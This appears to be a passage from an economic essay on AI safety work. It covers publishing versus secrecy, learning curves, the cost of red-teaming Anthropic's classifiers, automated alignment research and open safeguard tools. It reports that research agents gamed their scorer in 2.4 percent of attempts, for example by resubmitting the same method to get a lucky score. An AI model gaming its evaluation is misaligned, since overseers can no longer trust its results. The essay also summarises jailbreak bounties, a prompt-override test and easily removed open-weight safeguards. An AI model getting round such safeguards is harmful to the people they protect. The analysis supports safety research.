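Delaney and colleagues expect that a company with a good reputation for safety will find it easier to attract talented staff and customers. Publishing is one way to earn that reputation, because it lets outsiders see the company's work. It probably also helps with hiring because researchers build their careers on published work, so a company that forbids it may have to pay them more.

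A leading developer may also publish safety techniques to influence standards. Regulators will consider what is feasible when deciding what to require, and a published classifier that adds about 1 percent to computing costs makes it harder for competitors to argue that a similar safeguard would be too expensive. I know of no direct evidence that this incentive has motivated any developer.

Publishing costs a company less when it earns its money from something else. Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and sells access to Qwen on its own cloud service, so wider use of the free product can bring customers to the paid one. An Anthropic paper on classifiers has a weaker effect of this kind, because it gives business customers a reason to trust Claude, which Anthropic charges for.

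The obvious reason for secrecy is competitive advantage. Safety research can also make a model more capable, as training on human feedback did, and publishing it then helps rivals compete. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may worry about what foreign governments could learn, or may not want to spend time writing papers.

Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability work relatively harmless to publish, but think some work on resisting attacks is safer kept private because it could show attackers how to defeat the defence. To avoid helping attackers, Cunningham's team illustrated one type of attack with a riddle about making hydrochloric acid, which school textbooks already explain.

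The legal risk comes mostly from logs and incident records. A company that publishes evidence of harm may be giving that evidence to people suing the company. Strauss and colleagues think companies will probably need legal protections before researchers get much access to such data. They also point out that a company has little reason to look hard for findings that could hurt its sales.

These motives favour publishing the paper but keeping the data and records private, because developers gain reputation and recruits by sharing ideas and methods, while the danger from attackers and lawsuits comes mainly from releasing the files. Anthropic's handling of its classifiers fits this pattern well, but one case can't show that the pattern is general.

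### A model of strategic openness

An incumbent may also limit what it discloses to keep competitors out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this choice formally in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. They measure openness by how easily a business customer can inspect, adapt and integrate an AI model, given its weights, documentation, tools and licence. This measure does not cover safety methods, so any application to them is an analogy.

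The model has two periods. In the first, the incumbent is the only supplier and chooses a licence fee and a level of openness, η. More openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. In the second period an entrant offers a rival model, and the incumbent's earlier disclosures make that one cheaper to adapt too. The incumbent's protection is the experience that the customer has built up with its model. If both suppliers charge the same low fee, the customer stays with the incumbent when

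kQ ≥ η

where Q is the customer's use in the first period and k is how much that experience lowers later costs. When k is small, the incumbent does best to disclose everything, charge a high fee and lose the customer later. At a middling k it can pay to restrict openness and keep the customer. When k is large, the incumbent may cut its fee and open up again, because the extra use strengthens its hold.

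A revised version of the paper adds a fixed cost of entry, e. With Xu and colleagues' illustrative parameters, the entrant's profit before paying e is about 2.81 × (1 + η) in arbitrary units, where η ranges from 0 if the incumbent discloses nothing to 1.5 if it discloses everything. That profit therefore ranges from about 2.81 to 7.03.

If entry costs more than 7.03, nobody enters even if the incumbent is fully open. If it costs less than 2.81, secrecy alone can't make entry unprofitable. Between those values, the incumbent can choose the level of openness at which the entrant would only break even. At an entry cost of 4.5, that level is 0.6, since 2.81 × 1.6 = 4.5. The entrant stays out and the incumbent charges the high fee.

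Suppose public research makes safety techniques cheaper and lowers the entry cost from 5.6 to 4.5, which is still within this middle range. By the same formula, the incumbent's best response is to cut its openness from 1.0 to 0.6, and the entrant still stays out. The incumbent can keep the entrant out this way unless the entry cost falls below 2.81.

I would not put much weight on the numbers, because Xu and colleagues did not estimate them from data. The result also requires the incumbent to commit publicly to its second-period fee before the entrant decides. For other parameter values, the middle range may include cases where the incumbent prefers a different strategy. Safety methods also differ from models. An incumbent gives up less revenue by hiding a classifier than by making its whole model harder to adapt, which favours secrecy. But safety is probably a small part of the cost of entry,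 so hiding a classifier would keep few entrants out.

In another variant of the model, which is relevant to the classifier paper, Xu and colleagues leave out the entry cost and reduce the benefit the entrant gets from the incumbent's disclosures. With the same illustrative parameters, the incumbent has no reason to restrict openness once that benefit falls below two-ninths of its original strength. By analogy, a developer risks little by publishing a detailed recipe if rivals can't do much with it, and withholding the data and records may be why the recipe is safe to publish.

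In the model, forcing firms to disclose can also either help or hurt society. With the illustrative parameters and entry costs in the middle range, a rule requiring full openness lets the entrant in and leaves society better off, even after subtracting the cost of entry. But if the incumbent had been charging a low fee to build up the customer's experience, the same rule can lead it to give up on keeping the customer and raise the fee, and society can end up worse off overall. These results apply to public disclosure. Xu and colleagues note that confidential disclosure to a regulator need not help rivals in the same way, and a safety rule could take that form.

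### A published method that needs secret data

Anthropic's classifiers may be hard to copy without attack data, even though they learn from synthetic examples. In the two-stage version, the team set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal records. In its experiments with probes, the team combined the probe's score with the classifier's in the mix that let the fewest attacks through. It then tested the probes on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers, which suggests that some other red-teamers' work had been.

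An entrant could copy the weights given to the probe and the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that equal weights were close to the best, and their finished system uses 55 percent for the probe and 45 percent for the classifier. These published numbers partly replace the secret data, although they may not be right for another model. The threshold is harder to copy because it depends on the entrant's own classifier.

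So a developer that publishes a method can't keep others from using it, but can still withhold the evidence that a particular copy works. An entrant without attack records might build a classifier that refuses as few harmless questions as Anthropic's but stops far fewer attacks, and it might not find out until an attack succeeded. In that case, publication would have narrowed the gap in safety costs but left much of the gap in how safe the systems are.

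It's hard to tell why a developer keeps such records private, because fear of attackers and commercial advantage are both reasons to do so. If another developer with good security asked for the records under a confidentiality agreement, a company worried only about attackers would have little reason to refuse.

### A secret method that leaves with its inventors

Even if a developer publishes nothing about a technique, the researchers who built it know how to reproduce it, and they can change jobs. Redwood Research counts new hires among the ways advances leak between companies. Jan Leike, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 classifier paper, previously worked at OpenAI. His case shows that people who would know an unpublished technique move between the leading firms, though it doesn't show that a secret went with him, because OpenAI had already published its basic method of alignment training.

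Employees who move to a competitor can take roughly what they remember: the idea, most of the recipe and a good sense of what doesn't work. They can't lawfully take the training data, the weights or the attack records. A secret recipe may therefore reach a competitor within months through a single hire, while the data behind even a published recipe stays with its developer.

A recipe that leaks through hiring reaches fewer firms than a published one, because a researcher usually works for only one firm, and the richest firms can bid the most for her. The firms that get the recipe this way also pay for it. Suppose a researcher's knowledge would save any developer $5 million in experiments and two developers want to hire her. They will bid her pay up towards that amount, and the winner will keep little of the saving.

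Entrants sometimes win these contests by offering a share in the company and a larger role in running it. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI.

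## Red-teaming, data and learning from experience

Most of a firm's accumulated experience stays at the firm when its researchers change jobs. If that experience makes the next round of safety work cheaper, an incumbent's costs will keep falling as it does more of the work, and an entrant won't get the same savings from reading every published paper.

### The learning curve

Economists describe this effect with a learning curve, which relates a firm's unit cost to everything it has produced so far. The usual form is

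c(x) = c₁ × x^(−b)

where x is cumulative output, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of output cuts the cost by the same percentage. In an example from GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a guide by the US government's audit office, the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 cost $90 and the first 40 cost $81.

The idea of a learning curve came from aircraft factories, where the engineer T. P. Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N^(−1/3), or about 21 percent each time the number built doubled. Kenneth Arrow brought such learning into economic theory in 1962. According to Geanakoplos's *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from repeating old ones. Spence's *The Learning Curve and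 Competition* (1981) models competing firms that learn this way and examines what happens when one firm's learning spills over to others.

If the cost of safety work falls 20 percent with each doubling of experience, b is about 0.32. An incumbent with 100 times the entrant's experience would then have a unit cost about 23 percent of the entrant's (100^(−0.32) ≈ 0.23).

Now suppose a third of each firm's experience reaches the other. If the entrant has 1 unit of its own, it now has the benefit of 1 + 100/3, or about 34 units, while the incumbent has 100 + 1/3. The incumbent's effective experience is only 2.9 times the entrant's, and its unit cost rises to 71 percent of the entrant's. The first bit of spillover matters most:

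| Share of each firm's experience that reaches the other | Incumbent's unit cost as a share of the entrant's |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| A tenth | 49% |
| A third | 71% |
| Two-thirds | 88% |

A third is close to the best-known estimate from another industry. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied quarterly shipments by 32 makers of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. As much as 90 percent of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that share can drop below 10 percent with experience. The makers' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming that firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

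Irwin and Klenow found that chip production costs fell by about 20 percent on average with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned roughly three times as much from making one more chip as it did from a rival making one more. Knowledge spread between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country, which is relevant when many of the entrants are Chinese and the incumbents American. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how it spread, since joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and engineers trading information would all fit the data.

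Rivals' combined output was typically more than three times any one firm's, so a firm got more useful experience from its rivals than from its own factories. The same could hold in AI. If three incumbents each have 100 times an entrant's experience, and all four firms learn from one another at the one-third rate, each incumbent's unit cost is 85 percent of the entrant's.

### Whether safety work follows the curve

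All of these figures are based on the assumption that safety work gets cheaper with experience, as chips and airframes do. No developer appears to have published the unit cost of its safety work alongside a measure of experience, so nobody outside the companies can estimate b.

Even in manufacturing, economists disagree about what causes the learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, calls the fall in unit costs as cumulative output rises one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that there is too little direct evidence that organisational learning causes it. Two of Wright's three explanations for his airframe data are also consistent with economies of scale, which depend on current output. If scale is the cause, an entrant that grows quickly can catch up without matching the incumbents' years of experience.

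*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip making mainly to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs, and much less to production volume alone. Anthropic's classifiers seem to fit this explanation better than a simple learning curve. Between the first and last of four rounds of red-teaming, the company's cumulative red-team queries rose about 2.4 times, from 695,000 to 1.69 million. With a learning curve of 20 percent per doubling, costs should have fallen by about a quarter, but the classifiers' computing cost fell by 96.5 percent, mostly because the team redesigned them. Red-team queries are a crude measure of experience, but no plausible measure would make a 20 percent learning curve explain a fall that steep.

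Experience can also fade. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that the simple learning curve did not fit production data for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. Experience lost value over time, and only part of it carried over from one version of the aircraft to the next. Irwin and Klenow found significant carry-over between generations of memory chips in only two of seven cases.

Safety experience probably loses value over time too, because attackers change their methods and developers replace their models every few months. If half of a firm's experience became useless each year, work from three years ago would keep an eighth of its value. An incumbent's head start would then matter much less than how much safety work it is doing now. The incumbent would still be ahead, since it does more of that work, but the entrant wouldn't need to match all of the incumbent's past work.

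### What user data adds

An incumbent's users also generate data, though Anthropic used less of it for training than one might expect. It trained its first classifiers mostly on synthetic examples, and Sharma and colleagues got more harmless examples from outside contractors rather than from production data. An entrant with no users could get training data in the same ways.

Live traffic is more useful for finding out what attackers are trying. Suppose one query in a million is part of a serious attack. The incumbent in the earlier example, with 10 billion queries a year, would see 10,000 such queries, and the entrant, with 100 million, would see 100. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that on a live service it could look for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. An entrant can do the same but will have far fewer cases to learn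 from.

Sharing threat information would help the entrant. If the incumbent shared a tenth of its 10,000 cases, the entrant would have about 1,100 instead of 100. If the entrant also shared a tenth of its cases, the incumbent would gain only 10. Because the incumbent gains so little, voluntary sharing is harder to arrange between a large firm and a small one than between two large ones.

### How often Anthropic's classifiers failed

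Red-teaming draws on experience, data and money, and Anthropic has published more numbers about it than most developers. To test the prototype of its first classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to search for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the search (range 3,242 to 7,417), and none of them found one.

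Anthropic then opened a revised system to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four participants cleared all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, but none did so in the first five days.

The 2026 paper reports results for four later systems, starting with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design. Cunningham and colleagues count a serious failure when an attack gets more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

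| System | Red-team queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Single classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Finished system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The finished system had the lowest failure rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of the four. But it failed only once, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 36,000 queries to one in 7.8 million. Even if it were no better than the previous generation, there would be about a 15 percent chance that at most one of the two systems' 14 failures would occur in its test.

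There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group fail less often than the old one. Together the three newer systems had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, while the old one had 13 in 695,000. If all four systems were equally likely to fail, a result at least this favourable to the newer designs would happen 4 to 5 percent of the time.

Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving attackers sample questions with marking criteria. These changes probably made the newer systems easier to break, in which case the table understates the improvement. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, which nobody in the programme had done. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.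 Bounty results are therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attackers could do.

### The cost of proof

Suppose a firm wants to show that its safeguard fails on fewer than a fraction p of attack queries. If each query has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no failures in n queries is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95 percent confident, the firm needs this to be at most 0.05, and because e^(−3) is about 0.05, it needs

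n ≈ 3/p

queries without a single failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 198,000, the rate in Anthropic's last test, it gives roughly 590,000 queries. If one attack gets through along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, or 940,000.

Because the formula does not include the firm's size, a developer with a thousand customers needs as many queries as one with a billion to support the same claim. The cost of proof is therefore a fixed cost, the F of the earlier formula. It also grows as systems improve, since demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many queries. Making a classifier cheaper to run does not reduce the number of queries needed.

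The rule of three is also optimistic when applied to red-teaming because it treats queries as independent. An attacker may use thousands of queries to refine one idea, so 590,000 queries provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

### What red-teaming costs

Participants in Anthropic's last test made about 114 queries an hour, so 590,000 queries would take about 5,200 hours. Bounty programmes cost less than hiring experienced researchers because most participants earn nothing. Payouts for the prototype test were $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and Anthropic paid $55,000 for the public test, or about $15 an hour. At $20 an hour, 5,200 hours would cost about $100,000. Experienced researchers at $150 an hour, a rate Anthropic has paid in other work, would cost about $780,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who run the programme and mark the answers.

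The entrant in the earlier example spends $50 million a year on inference, so this cost is between 0.2 and 1.6 percent of its bill, which it can afford. A claim ten times as strong would cost $1 million to $7.8 million, or 2 to 16 percent of the bill, and the firm would probably have to pay again when it changed its model or its classifier. The incumbent with a $10 billion bill would pay less than 0.1 percent of it even at the top of that range.

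Bounties also get more expensive as systems get safer, because attackers compare the prize with the time it takes to win it. The top reward was $15,000 for the prototype, and Cunningham and colleagues report maximum payouts of $25,000 to $35,000 for the later campaigns. The last test produced one serious failure in about 1,736 hours. A $35,000 payout for that failure would have come to about $20 for each hour the group spent. If failures became ten times rarer, the prize would have to rise to $350,000 to keep the same hourly return.

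An entrant may also struggle to attract attackers. Anthropic says that 13,960 people tried its public demonstration, which opened two days before the company announced any prize money. Many of them presumably came because the system protected Claude. Anthropic recruited through HackerOne, a commercial bounty platform that small firms can also use, but a small firm would probably have to pay more for the same effort.

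Firms that use the same safeguard can share the cost of showing that it works. If ten small firms used one supplier's classifier, the supplier could run the 590,000 queries once, and each firm would pay a tenth of the cost. Each firm would still have to check its own installation for bugs like the one in Anthropic's 2025 tests.

### Measuring false alarms is cheap

A developer also needs to know how often its safeguard refuses harmless questions, which is far easier to measure. If a tester observes k events, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimated rate, so estimating a rate to within a fifth takes about 96 events. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, observing 96 refusals takes about 190,000 exchanges.

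An entrant answering 100 million queries a year receives that many in about 17 hours. One employee could read the 96 refused exchanges in a day or two and separate the mistaken refusals from the correct ones. Cunningham and colleagues took their figure of 0.05 percent from a month of live Claude traffic, far more data than they needed for this purpose. A firm without users could use public conversations, though these may not resemble what its own customers will ask.

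A small firm can therefore adjust its false-alarm rate with confidence while knowing little about how many attacks get through. Competition could make this worse, because customers notice refusals but rarely notice successful attacks.

### Automated safety research

Labour accounts for most of the cost of red-teaming and of developing new safety methods. If AI agents can do this work, experience and headcount may matter less. The best evidence so far on developing methods is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme published in August.

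The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), unsupported claims and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, four agents surveyed the published research. Then five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

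Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 60 percent of the gap on one and 15 percent on the other would score 30 percent. A method that made no improvement on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. This made it hard to do well by overfitting a single test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

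The agents' methods improved all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way. On all seven behaviours, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

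The comparison favoured the agents, which could try, fail and try again, while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck, and the humans had about four ideas per behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, in a second experiment, 30 runs that started from a human's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

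Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of graphics processors. The code is public and Anthropic sells access to Opus 4.8, so an entrant could run the whole search on its own model for less than one engineer's monthly pay. An open-weight developer could use the methods directly, because they were developed on open-weight models.

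Some of the study's other results also favour entrants. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 generate training data for an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, against 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples, while two published open-weight training recipes used about 300,000 and over 1.4 million human or model comparisons. If 2,400 well-chosen examples can achieve much of the same effect, a large stock of data gives incumbents less of an advantage than it used to. But the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

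The agents also depend on what other people have published. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one experiment, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. If they are roughly right, automation makes published research more valuable to an entrant, and an incumbent that stops publishing hinders its competitors' agents as well as their staff.

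### What automation leaves to the large firms

The agents had a clear score to improve, but someone first had to notice each kind of bad behaviour, define it and build a reliable test. Those steps are not automated. Chen and colleagues point out that new failures may appear first in the most capable models, before anyone has a benchmark for them. If so, the firms that run those models will see them first and have the earliest chance to build the tests.

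Cheap automated research could be worse than useless for problems without a reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment involves many vague tasks that people are bad at checking. Agents working on them could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer would then be confident in a model that is not safe. A small firm is probably more exposed to this because it has fewer specialists who can spot the errors.

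Agents need monitoring even when their work is scored. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score through random variation. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the team had built monitors to read the agents' code and reasoning. An entrant can reuse those monitors because the code is public, but it would still need someone who understands what they miss.

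Incumbents also have better access to strong agents. They can use models before releasing them and keep some versions for themselves or selected partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. Nobody has measured how much this matters for safety research, because the study did not compare stronger and weaker agents on the same task. Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, got fairly close to the production result, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had already reached 151.6 on the index in April. A firm a few months behind may therefore be able to automate much of this work, at least for behaviours that people already know how to measure.

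Automating the attacks would reduce the cost of proof the most. If an agent costing $4 an hour were as good as a human red-teamer, the 5,200 hours behind a claim of one failure in 198,000 queries would cost about $21,000 instead of $100,000 to $780,000. The number of queries would stay the same, but almost any entrant could afford them.

Developers already automate part of red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues generated attacks with a version of their model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A new closed developer can do the same with its own model, though its attacks will be weaker than an incumbent's. A firm that builds on someone else's model usually can't make such a version, and the supplier's public model may refuse to generate attacks.

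Automated tests also measure resistance only to the attacks they generate. Anthropic reported that in one such test, 10,000 generated prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unguarded Claude and 4.4 percent against the guarded one, and that people broke the guarded system a few days later. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a developer relying only on synthetic tests can overfit to them, and they recommend regular human red-teaming as well. As long as that advice holds, firms of any size will have to pay for some human hours, and automation will save less than the difference in hourly rates.

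## Whether entrants can use published techniques, and whether they do

Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers and much of the method for building its classifiers. An entrant that uses either still needs engineers who understand it, computing power to run it and time to adapt it to its own model.

Economists call a firm's ability to use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out the idea in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) and developed it in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They argued that firms build this ability largely through their own research, because people who have worked on a problem are better at spotting a useful result and applying it. In the 1989 model, the knowledge a firm gains is

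z = M + γ(θS + T)

where M is the firm's own research, S is its rivals' research, θ is the share of that research that spills over, and T is knowledge from universities and governments. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. It rises with M, and it is lower when the outside knowledge is harder to learn.

A simple formula with this property is γ = M/(M + β), where β measures the difficulty of using outside knowledge. Suppose 30 units of outside knowledge are available and β is 4. An entrant that does 1 unit of its own research can use a fifth of the outside knowledge, so it gains 1 + 6 = 7 units. If it does 2 units, it can use a third and gains 2 + 10 = 12. The second unit of research adds 5 units of knowledge because it also lets the entrant use more of what others have published.

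Published research is therefore least useful to the firms that do the least research themselves. The earlier learning-curve example, in which a third of each firm's experience reached the other, did not include this effect. A skilled rival might absorb a third of what Anthropic knows, while a ten-person start-up might absorb far less.

Making the knowledge easier to use also helps. If someone turns a difficult paper into working software and β falls from 4 to 0.25, the entrant doing 1 unit of research can use 24 of the 30 units instead of 6.

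### Papers, tools, suppliers and imitation

An entrant can get a safety technique from a paper, an open tool, a supplier, or a leading firm's staff and outputs. Working from a paper takes the most skill. To rebuild Anthropic's probe, a team would have to write the training code, extract its own model's activations, collect examples and choose thresholds. A firm that builds on someone else's closed model can't do this, because it has no access to the activations.

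An open tool is working software or a trained model, so the entrant only has to install it, adapt it and judge whether it works. Buying a safeguard takes even less skill. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models sold through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, come with some protection, such as filters on inputs and outputs. A firm that runs an open model can also rent a filter, such as Mistral's moderation service. But the supplier decides, and can change, what the filter blocks. François and colleagues list control over safety tools and protection from unexpected updates among the advantages of an open ecosystem.

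An entrant can hire a leader's researchers, who bring the skill as well as the technique, but this is expensive. It can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model (distillation). The entrant's model may then pick up the leader's model's behaviour, including when to refuse, without the entrant learning how the leader taught it. In an Anthropic experiment, about 2,400 examples from another Claude model brought an unfinished Opus 4.8's audit score close to the released version's, which suggests that a model's outputs can transmit a good deal of safe behaviour. Distillation doesn't transmit classifiers or monitoring, which work outside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

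### OpenAI's open safety classifier

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free tool based on one of its own safety techniques. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools for online platforms. The tool comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it.

An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means labelling more examples and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a tool that instead takes a written policy and the content as input, then gives a verdict with its reasoning about how the policy applies. A firm can change the rules by editing the text. This removes much of the fixed cost F that goes into data and training.

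OpenAI first built this kind of system, called Safety Reasoner, for its own use, and trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the release as opening up a core component of OpenAI's safety stack. That is a little generous, because the released model is different from the internal one and did worse in OpenAI's main test.

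In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and asked it to classify text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy.

| Model | Texts classified correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
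| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety classification training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safety classification training | 32.1% |

The scores look low partly because a single mistake on any policy makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3 percent would mean the model was right about 86 percent of the time on each policy (0.463^(1/5) ≈ 0.86), and the internal tool about 88 percent. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so these figures are illustrative.

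The larger public model closes about 70 percent of the gap between plain gpt-oss-120b and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool. On two public data sets, the public models and Safety Reasoner performed about the same. OpenAI reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, both public models scored 82.9 percent and Safety Reasoner scored 82.8. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot, the public models scored 79.3 and 79.9 percent and Safety Reasoner scored 81.3. An entrant thus gets most of the incumbent's performance on ordinary moderation and rather less on difficult combinations of rules. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and its internal test used its own policies, so a firm with different rules might get different results.

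The tool can be expensive to run, even though its licence is free. OpenAI warns that it can take a lot of time and computing, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total computing. If an entrant spending $50 million a year on inference needed the same share, safety reasoning would cost it $8 million a year. OpenAI limits the expense with a two-stage design like Anthropic's. An entrant can copy this design, but it would also need the small classifiers used in the first stage.

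OpenAI also says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be the better choice for complex risks. So the free tool, like other ready-made defences, suits a firm with few labelled examples and little traffic.

The model also needs a policy to apply, and policies are hard to write. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers on six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful ideas about body image. OpenAI writes in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because the work takes both subject knowledge and AI expertise. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, says that developers often start from scratch. The published policies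 save developers some of that work, but OpenAI's complete internal policies remain private.

OpenAI also found a possible weakness when it tested whether a user's message could override a model's instructions and make it print a forbidden phrase. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for plain gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which it doesn't recommend for the tool. But a classifier also has to read text written by attackers, so a firm adopting the tool should probably run its own test for this weakness.

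### Other open tools and the trouble with combining them

Evaluation tools are easier to share than attack records. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models, so a small firm doesn't have to build its own testing software. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which runs on Inspect. Petri uses one AI agent to play the user in long conversations with the model under test, and another model to score the transcripts for worrying behaviour. An entrant still has to pay for computing and needs someone who can tell a real problem from a false alarm.

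Several developers of open models also publish safeguard classifiers that others can run, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. Free classifiers therefore don't come only from the companies that lead in closed models.

Choosing safety tools and combining them takes work. François and colleagues report on the Columbia Convening, a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 AI specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco. They say the lack of common standards makes safety methods slower and more expensive to deploy. Different groups build tools that do the same job, and the tools often don't work together. Developers who use open models have the most trouble with this because they have to assemble protections that come built into most closed models.

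Tools also go out of date as people find new uses for AI. François and colleagues cite speech-to-text systems that doctors use to record consultations, which have added invented treatments and violent language to patients' records. A filter for toxic chat would not have caught the invented treatments. Developers must also follow laws on copyright, child sexual abuse material and AI itself, some of which can require them to filter a system's inputs and outputs.

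François is the founding president of ROOST, so she has an interest in open tools, but the complaints are about those same tools and are specific enough to be believable. They also suggest that a common data format could make safety cheaper with little new research. If a firm needs six tools and every pair has to exchange data, it may have to write up to 15 connections (6 × 5 / 2). With a common format it would need only six, one for each tool. This saving would matter most to an entrant, since an incumbent has engineers to write the connections and has usually built its own system.

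### Safeguards that users can remove

Open-weight developers can't make the people who download a model run a classifier beside it, however good the classifier is. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe such safeguards as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

Making classifiers forty times cheaper therefore does little to stop deliberate misuse of an open-weight model. The developer could publish a probe with the weights, and hosts could run it at almost no cost. A company offering the model to the public might well run the probe, but someone who wants help with a weapon would run the model without it.

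Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that guard models still have some use because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point. The framework is unusual because an entrant helped to write it. Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety.

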